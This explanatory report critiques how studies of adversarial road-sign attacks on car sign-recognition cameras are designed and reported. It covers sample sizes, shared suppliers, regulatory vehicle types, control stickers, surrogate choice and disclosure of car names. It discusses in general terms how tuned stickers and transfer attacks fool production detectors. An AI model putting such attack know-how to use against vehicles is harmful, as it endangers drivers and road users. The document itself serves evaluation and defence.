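
Suppose 10% of car models are vulnerable. A randomly chosen model then has a 90% chance of resisting, and n independently chosen models all resist with probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 29, so if 29 models are tested and all resist, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the vulnerable share is below 10%.

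| To show that the vulnerable share is below | Models needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers use a one-sided limit because the question is only how high the share of vulnerable models could be. With the stricter two-sided method used for the confidence limits above, a tester would need 36 models to support the claim that the share is below 10%. If one of 29 models proved vulnerable, the one-sided upper limit would rise to about 15%, and the tester would need a total of 46 models, with no others vulnerable, to bring it below 10%.

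For speed-limit signs, Wang and colleagues found no successful attack on three car models. By the one-sided method, as many as 63% of car models could still be vulnerable.

The required sample is somewhat smaller if the market is small, because each test leaves fewer untested models that could be vulnerable. In a market of 50 car models, if 22 chosen at random all resisted the attack, that would be enough to rule out five or more vulnerable models.

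At about two hours per car, testing 29 models would take roughly 58 hours of driving. Obtaining the cars would probably be harder. The 10% limit would apply only to the attacks tested, and only if the test reliably detects a vulnerable car. Three drives per pattern may not be enough for that.

### What the overall p-value tests

Wang and colleagues say their overall success rate of 6.67% is statistically significant, with p below 0.02 in four different tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, is true. The researchers do not state the null hypothesis for these tests, so it is unclear what the p-values mean.

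The one-sample t-test can't have compared the success rate with zero, because 28 failures and two successes would then give a p-value of about 0.16. It may have compared the rate with the average published rate of 51.6%. If the 30 combinations were independent and each had a 51.6% chance of success, two or fewer successes would occur about twice in ten million experiments.

The 30 combinations of sign and car aren't independent. The researchers used each altered sign on two or three cars, and 12 of the combinations involve C2. Several attacks on C2 may succeed because its detector is unusually weak, and a pattern that lost its effect in printing may fail on every car. A statistical test that treats the combinations as 30 independent results therefore overstates the strength of the evidence.

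The study found one vulnerable car model in four, which gives confidence limits of 0.6% to 81% for the proportion of models that are vulnerable. If the unit were the trial instead, two successes in 30 independent trials would give limits of 0.8% to 22% for the success rate, and a reader might conclude that the attacks would work on at most about a fifth of new cars.

A rough test is to treat each car as one observation and calculate how often all four would fall below the published average of 51.6% by chance. If each car were equally likely to fall above or below that average, this would happen one time in 16, a p-value of about 0.06. The test understates the evidence because it ignores how far the cars fell below the average, which was a long way. The attacks very probably did worse on these cars than in the original papers. The p-value adds little to that conclusion because the published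 rates measured something else, and it doesn't show how the attacks would do on a fifth car.

### Do the four cars represent a third of the market?

The study also estimates that its results generalise to at least 33.2% of the commercial TSR systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is the combined sales of the five brands on its list of candidate cars, about 4.4 million vehicles, divided by the estimated number of vehicles sold with TSR, at most 13.3 million. That maximum is based on total sales of about 15.6 million vehicles, apparently leaving out Chevrolet and Subaru, the two leading brands for which the study found no direct evidence of TSR.

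The most obvious problem is that the researchers tested only four of the five brands. Those four account for between 19% and 30% of total sales, depending on which brand they left out. The range is wide because Toyota sold about 1.9 million vehicles and Mazda fewer than 0.4 million. The cars are anonymous, so readers can't work out the exact share.

The words "at least" aren't justified either, because both figures behind the 33.2% share are upper limits. The researchers say "at least" because 13.3 million is the most vehicles that could have TSR, so the true total may be smaller and the share larger. But their 4.4 million includes every vehicle those brands sold, with or without TSR. If many of them lacked it, the true share could be lower than 33.2%.

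A more serious problem is that the researchers tested one car model from each brand and credited it with the sales of the whole brand. A brand may sell a small saloon, a large SUV and a pickup truck, with different cameras and software. Wang and colleagues use the same method to credit an earlier test of one Tesla model with 3.8% of the market, Tesla's entire share.

Even accurate market shares would measure only how many cars belong to the groups the tester sampled, not how similar the cars in each group are. Testing one car tells us about a whole brand if all its cars use the same system, but about only one system if the brand uses five. To use sales figures properly, a tester would need to know which cars share a system.

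Sales matter when estimating what share of cars on the road is vulnerable, but not what share of car models is, since a rare sports car and a best-selling saloon each count as one model. If one of four models is vulnerable, it could account for 5% of the cars or 60%, depending on how many people buy it.

### Car models that share a supplier

When two brands share a supplier, testing the second partly repeats the test of the first. A single supplier can reach many models. Mobileye, for example, says in its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) that carmakers have installed its products in about 1,400 vehicle models and that more than 230 million vehicles contain its chips. It was working with more than 50 carmakers and shipped about 35.7 million systems that year, up from 29.0 million in 2024. Its basic product includes a speed limit indicator.

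Statisticians can estimate how much information such overlap removes. Suppose a tester has n car models in groups of k, one group per supplier. Let V be the variance of each model's result, and r the correlation between any two models with the same supplier. The results from one group, added together, have k variances of V and k × (k − 1) shared terms of r × V, which makes a total variance of

k × V × (1 + (k − 1)r).

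With no correlation the total would be k × V. The average is therefore as uncertain as one from a smaller number of independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Take 12 car models in three groups of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. They carry the information of 12 / 3.4, or about 3.5 independent models. If none of the 12 failed, a tester who ignored the suppliers would conclude with 95% confidence that the vulnerable share was below 22%. With an effective number of 3.5, the limit rises to about 57%. (This is an approximation, since the formula describes the variance of an average and not the exact limits for a few cars.)

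| Correlation within a supplier's group | Effective number of models, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 |

Adding more cars from the same three suppliers hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent models never exceeds 3.75. With four models per supplier, a tester would need about 99 models from about 25 suppliers to match 29 independent ones, and the market may not have that many suppliers of sign recognition.

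Nobody has measured the correlation for production cars, so 0.8 is only an illustration. The correlation probably also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Mobileye describes its newer chips as increasingly customisable. Carmakers can adapt the driving experience while keeping Mobileye's core software for perception and driving decisions. The detectors in two such cars might miss the same altered sign, but the cars might still differ in what they display or how they brake. The correlation could therefore be high for model-level success and lower for system-level success.

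Some of Mobileye's products also use maps that the company builds from data uploaded by other cars, more than 8 million of them by its estimate. If such a map includes the speed limit, a car could get the limit from it even when the camera misses the sign. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of a second source for 12 of the 13 brands with TSR, including every brand they tested, but they relied on websites and manuals, which may not mention one.

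A tester who knows that two cars have the same system has good reason to expect a failure in one to occur in the other. This correlation weakens a claim about the whole market but strengthens a narrower claim about one supplier's customers. Wang and colleagues don't reveal the suppliers of their four cars, so readers can't adjust either claim for shared systems.

### One name, several systems

A model name and year may not identify a single system. Mobileye counts versions for different countries and years, among other variations, as separate models in its total of 1,400 vehicle models, so one model name could appear many times.

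Hardware differences can limit how far a result carries from one car model to another. McAfee's tape attack fooled cars with an older Mobileye camera but did not appear to affect a newer one. Among later generations, Mobileye says its EyeQ6 High chip processes ten times as many frames per second as the EyeQ5 High, with only twice the advertised computing power. A carmaker that switches chips can therefore run a different or larger network, and an old test result may not apply to it. The chip can also change while the product name stays the same. Mobileye's SuperVision, an assisted-driving system, uses two EyeQ5 chips and is due to use two EyeQ6 chips in launches expected from 2027.

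The number of cameras also varies. Mobileye sells systems that use a single front camera, while its SuperVision uses 11 cameras around the car. Two cars with cameras from the same supplier may therefore record the same sign through different lenses, and one may also record it with a second camera.

Mobileye updates SuperVision over the air, so a car's software can change after it is sold. Two cars from the same production line could react differently to a sign if only one has the latest update. Closely related research models have sometimes shared a weakness and sometimes not, so a tester can't assume that an update will stop an attack or leave it working.

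Region matters because road signs differ. The European Union's rules on intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit, list the speed limit signs used in each member state, as noted in NRSO's *European Commission supplementing Regulation on vehicles intelligent speed assistance systems* (2021), a notice on a Greek road-safety site. A test with an American 25 mph sign does not show whether a carmaker uses one network for all these signs or loads different software for different markets.

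A car model with two hardware generations, three software versions and two regional versions could exist in 12 variants under one name. Many of the variants may behave identically, but an outsider who has tested only one can't tell whether they do.

### What regulators treat as one vehicle type

Vehicle regulators face a similar problem because they approve thousands or millions of cars after testing very few. They must define which cars are alike enough for one approval to cover them. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), through which many countries agree on vehicle rules, uses different definitions for different purposes.

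UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) treats two vehicles as the same type for cyber security only if they share the manufacturer's designation and have essentially the same electronic architecture and external interfaces, as far as these affect security. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) also lists the manufacturer's designation first in its definition of a type for software updates. A manufacturer's name for a group of vehicles is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that their cameras run the same neural network.

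The definition of a vehicle type in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) comes closer to what a tester of adversarial signs would need. The regulation covers systems that assist the driver with both steering and speed. Vehicles are of one type if they don't differ in essential aspects such as the design of the assistance system and any vehicle features that significantly influence its performance. Two cars with the same software could therefore be different types if one had a windscreen that distorted the camera's view. But a car that lacks some optional features still belongs to the same type, so a test of one feature may not apply to every car of that type. The regulation has also been changing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*, a list of documents on the rule, includes amendments proposed in December 2024.

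The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) defines a vehicle type specifically for speed assistance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) also lets authorities approve a speed assistance system as a "separate technical unit", apart from any particular vehicle. Counting these units is sensible for a tester, since two cars with the same approved unit are not independent examples of speed assistance.

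Under Regulation No 171, a manufacturer must assign an identification number to the software relevant to the approval and notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle type. The authority can then extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. A manufacturer may also obtain a separate approval to distinguish software for cars already on the road from software in new cars. So two cars with the same name may need different approvals.

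Each identification number applies to an individual function, not to the whole car. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a note on interpreting the software-update rules, says that a manufacturer needs one for each approval assessed during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system. A tester could in principle use these numbers to check whether two cars run the same approved software, but Regulation No 171 lets manufacturers keep the number off the vehicle and declare the software versions to the authority instead. The United States is not part of this approval system, so the cars Wang and colleagues tested may have no such number.

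Regulators can draw conclusions about a whole vehicle type from one car because they have information that outside testers lack. For a cyber security approval, the authority tests a vehicle of the type, concentrating on the highest risks, and examines the manufacturer's documents, including its risk assessment and how it manages risks from suppliers. For driver assistance, the manufacturer submits a representative vehicle with a description of the system's design, and the authority can later check that production still matches the approved type. Regulators apply the result to other cars because they have evidence that those cars share the same design, not because of how many cars were tested.

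If an outside tester had proof that 20 car models run the same sign-recognition software on the same hardware, one test could support a claim about all 20, provided that their cameras and displays didn't differ in ways that affect the result. Without that proof, the tester can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another, or that results from two models are independent evidence.

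## How should a test across car models be designed and reported?

Regulators can extend a result from one car to a whole vehicle type because manufacturers show them the design. Outside testers have only the results of driving past printed signs, which they can misinterpret in many ways. Each step in the protocol below prevents a particular error.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker sees of the target and how many trials they get | Comparing a transfer attack with one that used hundreds of queries |
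| Fix the patterns, the number of drives and the definition of success in advance | Adjusting the sign to suit the car |
| Tune on several dissimilar surrogates | Mistaking a poorly matched surrogate for a robust car |
| Choose cars by supplier and hardware generation | Counting one recognition system twice |
| Include ordinary signs and signs with untuned stickers | Crediting the tuning with misses that the covering caused |
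| Film each sign from the test car and run the surrogate on the film | Mistaking a bad print for a robust car |
| Shuffle the order of the drives | Mistaking a change in the light for an effect of the pattern |
| Record hardware and software versions | Treating results from two different networks as results from one |
| Record everything the car shows or does | Merging a blank display, a wrong sign and a freeze into one "success" |

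### Before the first drive

A tester who watches the car react will be tempted to change the sign to make the attack work better. McAfee did this openly when it reduced its stickers to one strip of tape, so the tape result was no longer evidence of transfer. To prove that the patterns stayed the same, a tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the print files before the first drive. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file does.

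A test across car models should use more than one surrogate. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), researchers trained two surrogates the same way except for their random starting weights, made a set of adversarial pictures with each, and tried both sets on 100 target networks. The estimated transfer rates differed noticeably. The two surrogates in the four-car study had different architectures, but both were trained on the same pictures for each type of sign. A third surrogate trained on other pictures would have made the failures on C1, C3 and C4 more informative.

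Attack patterns also go out of date. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) tested eleven models that locate people in pictures. Some of the pictures came from an earlier project and showed people wearing shirts with patterns tuned against older detectors. Each of the newer models still found at least 95% of these people.

A camera behind the windscreen can show whether a printed pattern still works on the surrogate model it was designed on. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) mounted such a camera, drove towards printed signs at about 16 km/h, and ran the film through their own networks. In a test of a production car, the same kind of film would help explain why an attack failed. If the surrogate reads the altered sign correctly, the printing or the light made the pattern ineffective, and the drive is no evidence that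 the car is robust. If the surrogate misses the sign but the car displays it, the pattern still worked on the surrogate but did not change what the car showed.

### During the drives

If a tester finishes all the drives past one sign before changing to the next, a change in conditions, such as the angle of the sun on the windscreen, can look like an effect of the sign's pattern. To avoid this, the tester can divide the drives into rounds, with every sign appearing once per round in a new random order. The main drawback is the extra labour, since with 14 signs and three rounds, someone has to change the sign about 42 times instead of 14.

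One person should film the car's display, and another should score the film without seeing the road. An observer who knows which sign is up may interpret a brief flicker as the result they expect. The scorer should note whether the car showed the right sign, a wrong sign or nothing, and for how long. Readers can then apply their own definition of success, since earlier studies disagreed about whether a blank display counts.

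The tester should also record the software version before and after the series and prevent updates in between, because the same car may be a different target after an update.

### The control that the four-car study lacked

Wang and colleagues showed the cars two unaltered signs and 12 adversarial ones. None had an ordinary sticker of the same size in the same position, so any sticker in those places might have hidden the two STOP signs that C2 missed. Each attack had two versions, one made with each surrogate model, and only one version worked on C2. This suggests that the printed pattern mattered, but the two versions may have differed in darkness or in how much of the sign they covered.

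Other researchers have used several kinds of control. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) compared tuned patches with an ordinary picture of a toaster. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a test that displays patches on a screen, with a black screen and random noise as baselines. Liang and colleagues placed a plain grey square on the person in the same position as the tuned pattern.

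The effect of covering alone can be large, and it varies between networks. Liang and colleagues digitally added squares to 999 street pictures, each with one pedestrian. The model MiniCPM-V 4.6 located the pedestrian in about 510 of the unaltered pictures, but in only 366 with the grey square. The tuned pattern then defeated it in 9.6% of those 366, or about 35 pictures, so covering the person did far more damage to this model than tuning the pattern. InternVL3-2B, another model, located slightly more pedestrians with the grey square (305) than without it (about 276). A tester therefore can't assume that the covering effect measured on one car will be the same on another.

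Liang and colleagues remove this effect by counting only the pictures that a model gets right with the grey square:

conditional success rate = pictures right with grey but wrong with the tuned pattern ÷ pictures right with grey.

Suppose a model misses 30 of 100 people with the grey square and 60 with the tuned pattern, including the same 30. The raw success rate is 60%, which includes misses that any square would cause. Subtracting the grey rate gives 30%, but this is too low, because the pattern could only show an effect on the 70 people the model detected with the grey square. The conditional rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%.

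A car never makes exactly the same approach twice, so a tester can't match single drives in this way, but can compare series of drives past the sign with the tuned sticker and past its controls. Two useful controls are a plain grey sticker with the same outline and a copy of the tuned sticker cut into small squares and shuffled. The shuffled copy keeps the colours and most of the contrast but destroys the arrangement that the software tuned.

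| Tuned sticker | Grey sticker | Shuffled sticker | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car misses the sign | Car reads it | Car reads it | The tuned arrangement caused the miss, which supports transfer |
| Car misses the sign | Car misses it | Car misses it | Covering that part of the sign is enough |
| Car misses the sign | Car reads it | Car misses it | Any busy print in that place is enough |

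If the car misses the sign with each of the three stickers, the tuned arrangement could still have its own effect, hidden by the effect of covering part of the sign. Repeating the test with smaller stickers might reveal it.

Three drives per sign are barely enough for this comparison. Suppose the car misses the tuned sign every time and reads the grey one every time. If the stickers made no difference, the chance of all the misses falling on the tuned sign would be one in 20 with three drives per sign and one in 252 with five. These figures assume a random order of drives, which is another reason to shuffle them.

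The controls add little work, because only successful patterns need them. For C2, a follow-up would need the two successful signs, a grey and a shuffled version of each, and one ordinary sign. Five drives past each sign would make 35 passes, which would take about an hour and three quarters at the pace of the original test.

Appearing attacks need a different control, such as a similar picture made without guidance from a detector. Ma and colleagues tried this on open detectors. More than 80% of the guided pictures passed as the chosen sign, compared with 0.9% of the unguided ones for STOP signs and 0.3% for speed limits. They did not test the unguided pictures on the two commercial cars, so their results don't show whether guidance mattered there too. A second control is to ask people whether the pictures look like real signs. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% took the guided pictures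 for real signs, compared with 90% for ordinary signs.

### Average or best of several?

A tester who tries several patterns has to choose how to summarise the results. An average estimates the chance that a randomly chosen pattern will work, while the best of several describes an attacker who can try them all. Wang and colleagues tried six patterns on each of five functions, which gives an average of 6.67% (two of 30 combinations) and a best-of-six figure of 20% (one of five functions).

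The best-of-several success rate rises with the number of patterns the attacker tries. If each pattern had an independent 6.67% chance of working, at least one of six would work 34% of the time, and at least one of 20 would work 75% of the time. A report that gives only the best result must therefore state how many patterns the researchers tried. The observed rate of 20% is lower than 34% because both successes were on the same function, but five functions are too few for the difference to mean much.

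The best pattern's success rate also tends to be exaggerated if it comes from the same drives used to pick that pattern. If a tester makes three drives past each of six patterns that work half the time, there is a 55% chance that at least one pattern works all three times. To avoid this, the tester can pick the best pattern from one series of drives and then measure its success rate on a new series. The follow-up with control signs would provide those new drives.

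Wang and colleagues published the result for every combination, so readers can calculate both figures themselves. That is better than either summary alone.

### How selection raised the figures in DARTS

Sitawarin and colleagues made three kinds of altered sign: traffic signs with small changes, company logos, and custom signs with coloured shapes or text. Each was meant to make a network classify it as a specific traffic sign. They tuned the patterns on one network and tested transfer on a second, which they had trained on the same German road signs. For the drives, they printed two signs of each kind that had performed well against the first network in simulated conditions.

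| Kind of sign | Transfer, digital test of all patterns | White-box, drives, average of two signs | Transfer, drives, best sign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic signs | 7.1% | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| Logos | 14.3% | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Custom signs | 3.3% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

For two of the three kinds, the attack seems to work better on a network the attacker can't see than on the one it was tuned on. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that this is because the white-box figures are averages over two altered traffic signs, while the transfer figures cover only the better one. If the better sign scored 96.7%, the average of both could be anywhere between 48.3% and 96.7%.

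The gap between the digital test and the drives is much larger, and selection probably explains a good part of it. The two tests also measure different things, since the digital figures are shares of patterns and the drive figures are shares of video frames. These results support the researchers' conclusion that rates above 90% are possible with appropriately chosen examples. Taking 96.7% as the chance that a new altered sign will transfer would be a serious mistake.

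It also matters how the researchers chose the best sign, which the paper leaves unclear. An attacker can rank signs by their results on the surrogate without access to the target, so doing this is a legitimate part of a transfer attack. If the researchers instead ranked signs by their results on the target, they had to test each one there, and they should report those tests as part of the attacker's access.

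### Choosing surrogates by internal similarity

Testers usually choose surrogates by habit or availability. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes choosing them by how similarly they represent images, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA).

To calculate CKA, a tester runs the same n pictures through two networks and records the activations, the numbers that a chosen layer produces for each picture. For each network, the tester then builds an n × n table showing how alike its activations are for every pair of pictures, and centres the table so that each row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two centred tables,

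CKA = sum of K_ij × L_ij ÷ √(sum of K_ij² × sum of L_ij²).

This is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if the same pictures are alike to the same relative degree in both networks, and close to 0 if the tables have nothing in common. The layers can have different sizes, because both tables are n × n. Averaging over pairs of layers gives one score for the two networks.

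Cox and Bunzel recommend testing with more than two surrogates, preferably five or more. At least one should have a similarity score of about 0.55 or higher with the target, and at least one should score about 0.35 or lower. They argue that a similar surrogate should share many of the target's weaknesses, while a dissimilar one may expose others. Suitable surrogates could be hard to find. The thresholds come from an earlier comparison of 20 image classifiers, whose scores averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so each threshold is two standard deviations from the average. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a typical network would average less than one match at either threshold among the other 19.

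The evidence that CKA predicts transfer is also weak. In the same comparison, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) found no correlation that was consistently strong across networks and attacks. The two most similar networks, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates.

A decision tree, a simple prediction program, did better for some attacks. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true transfer rate, but those rates varied little between networks (average 94%, standard deviation 3 points). For two common gradient attacks, whose transfer rates varied much more, the tree's predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, which may have let it identify individual networks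 and learn how vulnerable each one was without using CKA.

Most of the transfer rates were above 90%, but the attacks succeeded only 87% of the time on average against the network they had been tuned on. Attacks normally become weaker when transferred, so the transfer rates may include errors that the attacks didn't cause.

Gradient similarity has better support. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that gradient similarity and the smoothness of the surrogate both correlate strongly with transfer success. This agrees with the formula Demontis and colleagues derived.

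CKA requires the target's activations, and gradient similarity requires its gradients. A manufacturer can compute both before a car goes on sale, and Cox and Bunzel wrote their proposal for organisations testing their own "pre-production" networks. An outside tester can't compute either, because they see only an icon on the dashboard. The manufacturer could also skip predicting transfer and run thousands of transfer attacks on its own network, so CKA would mainly help it decide which surrogates to try first.

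An outsider can still use CKA to compare the surrogates with each other and avoid near-duplicates. If three candidates score very high against one another, tuning on all three may add little. The scores don't show, however, which surrogate is closest to the car.

### Naming the cars or hiding them

Another group needs the pattern and the name of the car to repeat a successful test, but someone who wants to misuse the result needs the same information. Wang and colleagues published pictures of the altered signs but not the names of the cars, and Ma and colleagues also hid details that could identify the brands they tested.

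Withholding the car model's name protects drivers while the manufacturer works on a fix, but it leaves owners uninformed and makes the result hard to check. There is less reason to withhold the name once a fix is available. If no fix is coming, owners have more need to know, but publishing the name also exposes them to attacks for longer.

A better arrangement would limit who gets the information and how long it stays restricted. The tester could give the car's identity and the print files to a second laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, and that laboratory could publish whether it got the same result. The agreement with the manufacturer could also set a date for naming the car publicly, with an extension if a fix is under way.

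Until then, the tester can publish a hash of a file containing the car's name, its software version and the raw results. The tester could later use the hash to prove that nobody had changed the file. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise anyone who knew the rest of its contents could identify the car by hashing a version of the file for each likely candidate.

A report could include details that help readers without identifying a car, such as whether any two of the tested cars share a supplier or hardware generation, if the tester knows. Even this might reveal too much if a study tests four cars from a published list of five, so a larger pool of candidates would let the report disclose more.

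### What cheaper tests can replace

Drives take hours per car, and a tester can settle some questions without them.

| Substitute | What it can validate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera and open detectors on a bench | Whether the pattern survives printing and works on the surrogates | How any production car reacts |
| Production camera unit on a bench | Whether that hardware and software misread the sign | What the whole car displays or does |
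| Computer reconstruction of a real scene | How distance, angle and light affect a fixed pattern | Whether a production camera would record the same image |
| Access through the supplier | Which cars share a system, and whether the detector or later software caused a result | Whether an independent tester would get the same result |
| System-level formulas | Roughly how frame-by-frame results translate into whole drives | Whether the target's detector makes the errors at all |

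A bench test, in which the camera views patterns on a screen, suits comparisons between many patterns because the picture can be changed quickly while the distance and lighting stay fixed. Production cameras are harder to test this way because they may need signals that the car normally supplies, such as its speed, and some cars recognise signs only while moving. A screen also emits light, whereas a printed sign reflects it, so a pattern that works on the bench still has to be printed and tested outdoors.

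Reconstructed scenes can cover more viewing conditions than a tester could arrange on a road. *AdvScene* (2026) keeps one finished patch fixed and varies the view of it within a reconstruction of a real place. Running open detectors on these views could show at which distances a pattern loses its effect. Wang and colleagues' formulas could then turn those results into an estimate for a whole drive, but the tester would have to assume a memorisation time, since nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact value for a given car.

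Supplier access would be the most informative substitute. A supplier could play the same recorded approach through several chip generations and software versions in an afternoon and see the detector's confidence in every frame. This would show whether a car displayed an altered sign correctly because the detector read it throughout the approach or because the car retained a single detection. Because the supplier has an interest in the outcome, an outside tester should choose the recordings, fix the success rule beforehand, and drive at least one of the cars past the printed signs to check that it reacts as the replay predicts.
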